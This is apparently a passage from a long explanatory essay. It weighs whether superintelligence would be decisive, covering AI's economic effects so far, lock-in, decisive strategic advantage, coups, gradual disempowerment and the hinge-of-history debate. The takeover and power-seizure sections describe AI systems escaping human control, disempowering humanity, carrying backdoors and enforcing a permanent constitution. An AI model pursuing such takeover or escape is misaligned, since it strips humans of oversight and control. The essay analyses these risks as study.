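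Some rules cause delay on purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. AI could prepare the paperwork in minutes, but only people can decide to shorten the notice period. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to help AI companies influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries that keep slow permit processes to fall behind those that drop them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI lie outside AI systems, and should, so AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Competition would probably weaken rules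 on factories and weapons first, because countries that move slowly in those areas lose ground to faster ones. Courts and drug regulators face much less competitive pressure.

Even where AI removes a bottleneck, society may not benefit. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write ten times as many arguments, neither side gains an advantage and the judge has ten times as much to read.

### What the economic data show so far

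Most businesses still make little use of AI. About a quarter of US firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Executives told Peck that companies are spending billions on AI tools but mostly have not worked out what to do next (*AI's anti-change agents*, 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share has stopped growing.

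Productivity has grown at a respectable pace, but AI does not seem to be the main reason. US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, whom Feng (2026) interviewed for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), puts average growth at the same 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT. Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment cannot explain, has fallen in 2026.

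According to a projection in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, building data centres will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway and telecoms booms took. Yet Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that this construction has raised US GDP by only about 0.3% so far, since companies import most of the equipment and imports do not add to GDP. Including the stock market boom that came with it, the figure is about 0.6%. These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, and that spending would raise GDP for a while even if AI turned out to be useless. Furman describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large".

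This evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than the expectation that AI would have transformed the economy by now. But weak productivity figures are also common in the early years of an important technology. Suppose a firm with 100 workers hires ten more to work out how to use AI. Until they succeed, the firm produces the same amount with 10% more labour, so its measured productivity falls by 9%, even if the gains eventually far exceed the cost of hiring them. Economists call this dip and recovery a J-curve. Furman told Feng that some firms are in the dip, most have not used AI on a large scale, and perhaps 10% are already making large gains. Official statistics may also miss some gains because, as the research organisation RAND explains, quality improvements, services and investment in things like software and know-how are hard to measure.

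None of this shows that large gains will follow. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 forecasts that used the same formula but reached very different results because their assumptions differed. Data from 2026 also cannot directly test the century-in-a-decade argument, because the acceleration it predicts begins only when AI matches human researchers.

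### What the two camps agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with their *AI 2027* counterparts, explains that the two sides expect much the same near future. Both think that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it will behave like a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Before then, they expect industries to hand over tasks gradually, and people to move to the tasks that AI cannot yet do. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. So small economic effects in 2026 are what both sides expected.

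*AI 2027* predicts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade, after AI takes over AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree that it can come so soon. They think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because AI would first need long experience of real work, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

One forecast that both sides made already looks wrong. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in 2026 it resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Mathematics is unusual, though, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answer. In open-ended AI research, Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. Narayanan and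 Kapoor admit in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The faster progress METR measured at Anthropic should therefore make them somewhat less confident.

### How large a slow change could be

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that such growth would require AI to automate work quickly across the whole economy and to speed up technological progress. People would also have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap, which did not happen with food. Farms became vastly more productive, but people wanted only so much more food, so farming shrank to less than 1% of US GDP. Moll and Imas add that firms would need buyers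 for all the extra output and that AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of it.

They suggest 4% to 5% a year as a more reasonable figure. That is much slower than a century of progress in a decade, but at 4.7% a year, average income doubles in 15 years, whereas at the usual 2% it rises by about 35%. Furman's more cautious forecast is that AI will raise productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. Over thirty years, output per hour would then rise by 110% instead of 56%. An hour's work would end up producing about a third more than it would have without AI, but no single year would feel like a turning point, and governments would have decades to notice and correct mistakes.

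## Could the results last for good?

Whether superintelligence is decisive would depend more on whether its effects are permanent than on how large they are, because people can recover from a very bad change if they can still reverse it. Suppose one mistake makes everyone's life 50% worse for 30 years, and another makes it only 1% worse but lasts for 100,000 years. If the population stays the same, the first does as much harm as losing 15 good years (50% of 30), and the second as much as losing 1,000 (1% of 100,000).

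Writers on AI call an effect of the second kind lock-in. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Society can keep changing after a lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill gives the example of either the United States or China becoming the world's dominant power after building an aligned superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change a great deal over the centuries, but the range of likely futures could still be very different depending on which country won.

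### Extinction

Human extinction would be permanent, but another civilisation might eventually occupy this part of the universe. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop advanced intelligence and technology in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth will remain habitable. Even if none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

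If both chances are 50%, the chance that nobody replaces humanity is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If a replacement would also be as good, on average, as a human civilisation, preventing extinction makes the difference between a civilisation and none in only a quarter of cases. Its long-run value is then 75% lower than if no replacement were possible.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If a replacement were only half as good, the reduction would be 37.5%. MacAskill also warns that whatever killed all intelligent life might make Earth less habitable. If that cut the chance of a new intelligent species to 20%, the reduction would be 60%, even with equally good replacements. The calculation also leaves out the deaths of eight billion people, which are reason enough to prevent extinction.

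MacAskill argues against the belief that preventing extinction is the only way to affect the very distant future. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks this would be a loss in the long run must think that civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgement but refuse to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. A critic could reply that human futures are much more like each other than like any future run by AI. MacAskill answers that human futures could still differ enormously in value.

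*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) shows how much could depend on those differences. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but a future in which it survives would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would add 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%). Leaving the risks alone but making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%). The second gain is 36 times as large, but MacAskill concedes that it is probably harder to achieve. The 10% is also a guess that depends on how good a future people think is possible.

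### Takeover and decisive strategic advantage

To take over the world, an AI would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. This requires more than the ability to destroy. An AI could cause an existential catastrophe without such an advantage, for example by starting a war in which both it and human civilisation perished. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the superiority required depends on the era, since technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

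Winning control is also different from keeping it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines the advantage to include the ability to hold the position indefinitely. Bostrom uses a separate term for the lasting result, "singleton", which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

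In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book looked for historical examples of a decisive advantage. One suggested the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and local allies were largely responsible for the victories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, replied that an AI might also win by advising one side in a human war. Even if the Spanish advantage was decisive, it did not last for good. Mexico became independent in 1821, three centuries after Cortés took the Aztec capital. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, another of the group's examples, lasted only four years.

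The feedback model gives a rough idea of how a company or country could get so far ahead. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. When the second company starts, the leader's software is twice as efficient. If r is 1, it stays twice as efficient. If r is 0.7, the leader's advantage shrinks to about 1.3 times by the end of its third year. If r is 1.2, the advantage grows to about five times by then and about 41 times a year later, though r would probably fall before the gap became that wide. The dispute over an intelligence explosion therefore also bears on whether a small lead could become decisive.

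Even a very large gain in productivity might not give a project a decisive advantage. One member of the reading group argued that a project would only have to outproduce part of the world, such as the armies that could stop it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of world output, and that at 1,000 times it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Others could also seize its assets by force. Christiano accepted that very fast progress could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but saw little reason to expect one otherwise.

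*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives more reasons for doubt. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's AI, but not one whose AI was slightly less advanced. Rivals could steal the leader's models, because AI companies are unlikely to have good enough cybersecurity soon. They could also sabotage the leader's project or even attack it with missiles.

Fear of such an advantage could therefore cause a disaster before anyone had it. A government might risk nuclear war if it expected the winner of an AI race to end other countries' independence, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that at most one side could win such a race, and that people everywhere could lose if the AI escaped human control.

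### Seizure of power by a few people

A country that won the race might not stay under the control of its own government. Amadori and colleagues point out that an engineer or a foreign hacker could insert a backdoor, a hidden way of controlling the AI system. Leaders with exclusive access to advanced AI could also use it to plan a coup, write propaganda and find weaknesses in the constitution.

Until now, anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of many people. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the parliament building. Automated forces that obeyed whoever controlled them would remove that obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime could make its AI supporters permanently loyal much more easily than its human ones.

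The point of no return could come well before anyone had the technology to rule forever. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably stay in power for ten years. It uses those years to secure its power for the next 20, and those 20 to secure it for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each decade has about a one-in-38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Suppose instead that it has a 90% chance of surviving the first 10 years, the same chance of surviving the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. It would then have a 35% chance of surviving ten such periods, which total more than 10,000 years. If the chance of falling also halved with each period, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling. Permanent rule therefore requires a regime to keep reducing its yearly risk of falling, which none has managed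 for long.

MacAskill expects a world dictatorship to be especially bad because people who seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and because a dictator would never have to listen to opposing moral arguments. A dictator could still give up power, so dictatorship would not guarantee any particular future, but it would make some of the worst ones much more likely.

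### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without any coup or sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems need people to do the work. The researchers think this is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human work.

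In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, a company that insisted on human staff or close human oversight would lose business to those that did not. People might start to become less competitive even before AI could do their jobs, because neither they nor their employers would want to pay for training in skills that AI was about to make worthless.

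Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which can be less attentive to its citizens. The AI-funded state would have less reason to educate them or protect their rights. It could also use AI to detect and prevent unrest, so people would no longer have strikes and revolts as a last resort.

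Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive no matter how much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems might not keep one another in check, though many people would expect them to. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, they say, people would depend on the state for money when the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and then use the new laws to become even richer.

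The result might not look like a catastrophe at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", because people would have given up the economic and political power they would need to reverse it.

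Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who saw their influence shrink would organise, argue and fight back, as people have in earlier periods of upheaval. Jedlička expects serious conflict even before very advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless might similarly change events before that happens.

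This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance becomes harder as people lose economic and political power. Resistance therefore has the best chance while companies and governments still need people. It also might not leave power more widely shared, because a government could use the unrest to justify taking more control.

Values could also become fixed without anyone seizing power. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions. Each part slows change in the next, and values can converge on a consensus that is worse for most groups, or even all of them. The problem is worse in networks where a few people have a very large number of connections. The model shows how this could happen but doesn't estimate how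 strong the effect would be in a real society.

### How AI could keep a constitution in force

Even the most successful rulers have eventually died, and their successors have reinterpreted or ignored their instructions. MacAskill recounts a method from *AGI and Lock-in* by which the rulers of a dominant power could avoid this:

1. They align an AGI so that it understands a constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
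2. They give it the power to do so, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that do not.
3. They store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. As the AGIs in charge learn and change, they reload the original from time to time to check that its successors still have the same goals.

The third step would require few resources and be very reliable. Suppose there are ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and the AGI replaces any that are lost. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. Software can also detect and repair small copying errors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could interrupt such an institution.

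The first step is much harder, because nobody yet knows how to align an AGI reliably. If the rulers made a slight error in the alignment, the same system would protect that error. In the fourth step, the original AGI would have no information about later events, so somebody would have to explain them, and a dishonest explanation could change its verdict.

MacAskill compares the fourth step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it. Madison owned slaves, so the comparison also shows why people might regret a constitution that followed its framers' views forever.

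The method could work without one power ruling the world. A country could use it at home, and its constitution would last as long as the country kept its share of power. Two countries could also use it to enforce a treaty, provided each could verify what the other's AI systems were designed to do.

### Would the effects wash out?

The main objection is that societies have always kept changing. Empires fall, religions split, and children reject their parents' values. An action's effects "wash out" by a certain date if the action makes little or no predictable difference to how good the world is after that date. If nearly all effects wash out within a few centuries, we need a reason to think the effects of superintelligence would be different.

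MacAskill replies that history could settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. Past upheaval shows that the causes of change have been strong, but not that they will last forever. He argues that advanced AI could end several of these causes.

A ruler's death is one of the things that can end a regime, but medicine might stop ageing, and a digital mind would not age at all. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

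New generations also bring new values, but future rulers or parents might be able to choose what their successors want. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, whose designers would choose their preferences. A dictator could design a population that sincerely approved of the regime, and would then not need secret police. Even in a free society, values could stop changing if parents passed on their own opinions perfectly. That would end moral progress if it depends on young people disagreeing with their elders.

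People might even change themselves to make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer, for example, could choose to become so certain of the faith that no later evidence could raise a doubt. If that believer also lived for thousands of years, they could hold the same belief, and perhaps the same office, the whole time.

New technology could stop upsetting the social order once there was little left to discover. Rivals might disappear under a world government, or they might survive but be unable to conquer one another. MacAskill thinks the second outcome is more likely than not among groups that had settled different stars. An attacker would have to cross light years in full view of the defenders, who could surround their star with dust that would destroy fast-moving ships. Whoever claimed a star first might then keep it indefinitely.

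Rivalry seems the hardest of these causes to remove. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the argument, asks what would happen if several immortal powers had conflicting values. Natural selection among them might keep values changing for as long as they competed. MacAskill's answer depends on defence staying much easier than attack, but castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to beat them. He also accepts that ideas could spread between groups that could not conquer each other. His argument is therefore stronger for a world under one government than for a world of many powers.

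The objection is also overstated, because some past changes have lasted. Extinct species have stayed extinct. The Catholic Church's campaign against the Cathars, a Christian sect in medieval France, helped to wipe out their religion across Europe by 1350. Most such changes removed something, though, and keeping a complicated institution working as its founders intended is much harder.

Even people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among that argument's weakest points and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

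MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. If the future will be either very good or very bad, with a 50% chance of each, a fall of a third would be like learning enough by 2100 to raise the chance of one outcome to about 79%. MacAskill expects most of the fall to come from events other than extinction or disempowerment by AI, such as a concentration of power among people. He bases the figure on his own judgement rather than a detailed model, and even if it is right, about two-thirds of the variance would remain after this century.

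## Is it believable that our own time is the decisive one?

Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive, because people would soon have much greater powers to change their surroundings, themselves and their descendants. If they used those powers wisely, they could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, this period may be the most critical in the universe's history. But Parfit hardly argued for any of this in print. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) tried to make the claim precise enough to assess and concluded that it was probably false.

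### Pivotal times and influential times

MacAskill defines the "influentialness" of a time as how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of money or effort directly at that time instead of investing it. The hinge claim is that people alive today are among the most influential (the top million, say) of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

This definition suits the choice between giving now and giving later. At 5% a year above inflation, invested money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Anyone who cares equally about people at all times therefore has a strong reason to invest and let later generations spend the money, unless today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

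A time can be pivotal without being influential. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future but had no way of knowing it, and so could not have used the chance to do good on purpose. The arrival of superintelligence could similarly decide the future without making anyone today influential, if nobody could tell which actions would help. Later people might do more good even with worse opportunities, because they would understand more. If you have a 60% chance of finding the right use for some money and your granddaughter will have an 80% chance, leaving it to her makes it more likely to be used well.

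### The odds against living at the hinge

MacAskill's main argument starts from the number of people still to come. He says that before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random pick from the population. A random person in Scotland, for example, has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people. If 100 trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If people settled only 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come, and the chance would fall to one in a million trillion.

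Evidence can overcome such odds, but it has to be extremely strong. Statisticians measure its strength with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule for using it is simple:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million (odds of 1 to 99,999,999) to 1 in 10 (odds of 1 to 9) takes a Bayes factor of 99,999,999 ÷ 9, or about 11 million. (MacAskill divides the probabilities instead of the odds and gets 10 million, which makes little difference here.) A medical trial that just reaches the usual significance threshold, p = 0.05, has a Bayes factor of about 3. The evidence that we live at the hinge would therefore have to be more than 3 million times as strong as such a trial. When MacAskill was writing, that evidence consisted of informal arguments that few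 outside critics had examined.

The comparison makes the task sound harder than it is, because the Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would together give 3^15, or about 14 million. But most arguments that we live at the hinge rely on the same few assumptions about new technology, so they are not very independent.

MacAskill also calls the hinge claim "fishy", which is different from unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is fantastically unlikely, but if you dealt an ordinary-looking one you would still believe your eyes. If the cards came out in perfect order, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. People who conclude that they live at the most important moment in history should similarly suspect their own reasoning, because this is an easy mistake to make. Li Si, a minister of the Chinese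 state of Qin, told his king in the third century BC that the chance to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did conquer its rivals, but its dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. (Emperors went on ruling China, with interruptions, until 1912, so Li Si was not entirely wrong.)

In an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill quantified this suspicion. If people living at the most influential time were certain to see strong evidence for it, and people at an ordinary time had a 1% chance of seeing equally convincing evidence, the Bayes factor would be 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100. Seeing such evidence would raise a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000.

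### Where should the odds start?

This argument depends almost entirely on the starting probability. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill gets such a low probability by assuming that humanity will last for a very long time. Parfit thought the present was decisive largely because humanity might not last that long. On MacAskill's definition, anyone who knew that we live at the hinge of history would also know that humanity would survive for a very long time, and so would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

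Suppose instead that nobody knows how many people are to come, and let N be that number in millions. The chance of being among the top million is then the average of 1/N across possible futures. This can be far higher than 1 divided by the average N, because the average of 1/N depends mostly on short futures, while the average N depends mostly on long ones. Mogensen gives the example of a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone adds to the average 10% × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times one in a million trillion.

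MacAskill can keep the low probability by applying it to the combined claim that we are among the most influential people and that a vast future lies ahead, as he did in a 2020 correction to his 2019 post. He points out that people who believe in lock-in or in unusual danger today are committed to both parts of that claim, at least if humanity acts wisely.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, had already objected in a comment on the 2019 post that the chance should be higher for early times than for late ones. Early extinction or lock-in would prevent any later turning point. Ord suggests a rule from the mathematician Laplace, under which an event that has not happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century would be 1 in 2,002. But Ord would rather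 count lives than centuries, which raises the chance to about 5%, because about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. His preferred variant of the rule gives 2.5%.

| Starting probability | Where it comes from | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | MacAskill, with 100 trillion people to come | 11 million |
| 1 in 77,000 | Mogensen, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last | 8,600 |
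| 1 in 40 | Ord's preferred rule | 4.3 |
| 1 in 20 | Laplace's rule | 2.1 |

With either of Ord's figures, fairly weak evidence would be enough. But those figures give the chance that a decisive event happens this century, and such an event would not make anyone influential if nobody could affect it. MacAskill also replied that the rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. Under it, the first person who ever lived should have seen a 50% chance of being the strongest person of all time, even knowing that billions of people would follow. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength. This seems right, because extinction prevents later turning points, whereas a strong person does not prevent a stronger one from being born later. Ord's best objection is that MacAskill's method would have us treat extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century as almost impossible before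 looking at any evidence.

Ord offers the exact rule only as an illustration. He concedes that if the starting probability falls over time at some unknown rate, neither he nor MacAskill can win the argument by appealing to that probability. Even someone who gave Ord's 5% only a one-in-ten chance of being the right starting point would begin at about 1 in 200, and would need a Bayes factor of about 22 to reach 1 in 10. The size of the future is therefore a good reason to be suspicious of the hinge claim, but not to dismiss it without looking at the evidence.

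Our time is also unusual in ways that MacAskill accepts as evidence that it is decisive. Everyone still lives on one planet, so a single catastrophe could kill everyone, and one person's resources are a larger share of the total than they would be in a civilisation spread across the galaxy. Economic growth is also unusually fast, and it cannot last. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce ten million trillion times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Dangerous technologies are more likely to appear during rapid growth than during slower growth.

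But this evidence points to a long period rather than to our own lifetimes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential century falls within the 10,000 years in which fast growth is possible. If that chance is spread evenly over the 100 centuries, each has a 0.1% chance. In the 2019 post, MacAskill put the chance for this century between 0.1% and 1%, and said the range felt "very made-up and very unstable".

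### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill also has an argument that does not depend on the starting probability. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice formed in piles of straw, and usually thought slavery was natural. Such a person could not have known about most threats to humanity and could have done nothing about them anyway. MacAskill thinks that person would have done better to pass money on to us than to try to improve the long-run future directly. The same seems true even of 1970, when scientists had not yet developed the idea of nuclear winter and nobody could do much about the risks of AI. If influence has risen because knowledge has grown, and knowledge keeps growing, later people should be more influential than we are.

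Mogensen points out that this argument is in tension with the previous one. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential so far should start at 1 in 100,000 at most. Yet MacAskill believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them. If fairly ordinary historical evidence is enough for him to accept that, long odds are less of an obstacle than they seemed.

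It is also unclear what counts as investing. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investing, but seems to treat other lasting changes in people's values as direct spending. Persuading people to care about strangers would then be an investment, while persuading them to abolish torture would not. The distinction matters because people in the past may have had their greatest influence by shaping what later generations believed.

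Mogensen argues that, even with a clear distinction, a rise in what direct spending can achieve would not show that saving is better. Suppose that £100 did one unit of good in 1600 whether someone spent it or invested it, and now does ten units either way. Spending has become ten times as effective, but so has investing, so the trend gives no reason to prefer either. The trend could also end abruptly if one generation made choices that nobody could later reverse. Its successors would then have less left to decide, even though they would know more.

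### Why MacAskill changed his view

In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill explained why he had become much more open to the idea that this is a special time. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and of an intelligence explosion soon afterwards.

Part of the reason was a comparison between forecasting by extending broad historical trends and forecasting by examining in detail what is driving events. MacAskill thought that people who used the detailed approach had been right about the spread of COVID, the date of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. This partly answers his worry about fishiness, because it is evidence that these people reason well. But he regretted keeping no formal score, and he admitted that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, did not share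 many of his views. The date of a vaccine is also much easier to predict than what will matter most over a million years. To raise a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, this kind of reasoning would have to produce a false alarm less than once in 11 million cases, and a handful of successes cannot show that it is that reliable.

MacAskill also said that the evidence about AI had become far better. He had once complained that the case for the hinge did not rest on data or trends. By 2025 researchers had measured rapid growth in computing power and software efficiency, and AI models were doing well on tests of AI research. These data partly address his complaint because they help researchers estimate when superintelligence might arrive, but they are much weaker evidence of whether its effects would last or whether anyone could improve them.

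His most useful reason was that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. The argument from fast economic growth had singled out the next few thousand years, but this one singles out the next five to ten years. Brookings projects that spending on data centres alone will average 3.63% of US GDP a year, and thirty times that would exceed the whole of GDP. Progress that depends on rapidly rising investment must therefore either reach AGI fairly soon or slow down, unless AI itself becomes the main cause of progress.

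When MacAskill explained his change of view, he did not return to the random-pick argument or the argument from rising influence. But his new forecasts suggest an answer to the argument from rising influence. If the decisive event is ten years away, money saved at 5% a year will grow by only 63% by then, not 17,000-fold. Human knowledge will also have little time to grow, unless AI helps people learn much faster.

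Nothing he said overturns the random-pick argument, but spending resources now rather than saving them makes sense if people today can do more good with them than anyone to whom they could pass them. They need not be among the most influential people of all time. MacAskill's 2025 reasons support this weaker claim fairly well if his forecasts are roughly right. They do not show that nobody in the next million years will matter more. He estimates that about two-thirds of the variance in the future's value will remain after this century, so later people could well matter more.

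### The time of perils

Parfit thought the present was decisive mainly because it was dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils", when a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to control that power. He thought some civilisations would perish and others would reach safety. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a model of Ord's to show how much depends on reaching that safety.

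Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Call the expected value of the whole future V. With probability 1 − r, people survive this century, gain v and then face the same future again, so V = (1 − r)(v + V). Solving this gives:

V = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

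Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of survival rises by f × r. Survival is worth v + V, which equals v/r, so the gain is:

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Halving the risk gains half a century, however large the risk is. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, but survival is worth only five centuries. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one percentage point, but survival is worth 50 centuries.

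Extinction would kill everyone alive, and half a century of human civilisation is still an enormous gain by ordinary standards, though it is far less than the millions of centuries longtermists often have in mind. A higher risk gives people more to prevent this century, but it also makes whatever they save more likely to be lost soon afterwards.

Assuming that later centuries are more valuable strengthens the case for reducing risk now, but not by much if the risk is high. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains 50 times this century's value if the risk per century is 0.2%, but only half of this century's value if it is 20%. If every century had the same value, even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only about 0.56 of a century's value.

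The stakes are much larger if the danger is temporary. The table, based on Thorstad's figures, shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth if risk is 20% per century during the time of perils and much lower afterwards.

| Risk per century after the time of perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
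| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The gain from reducing the risk now is large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the risk were 20% per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving 50 centuries, so whatever came after that would hardly affect the calculation.

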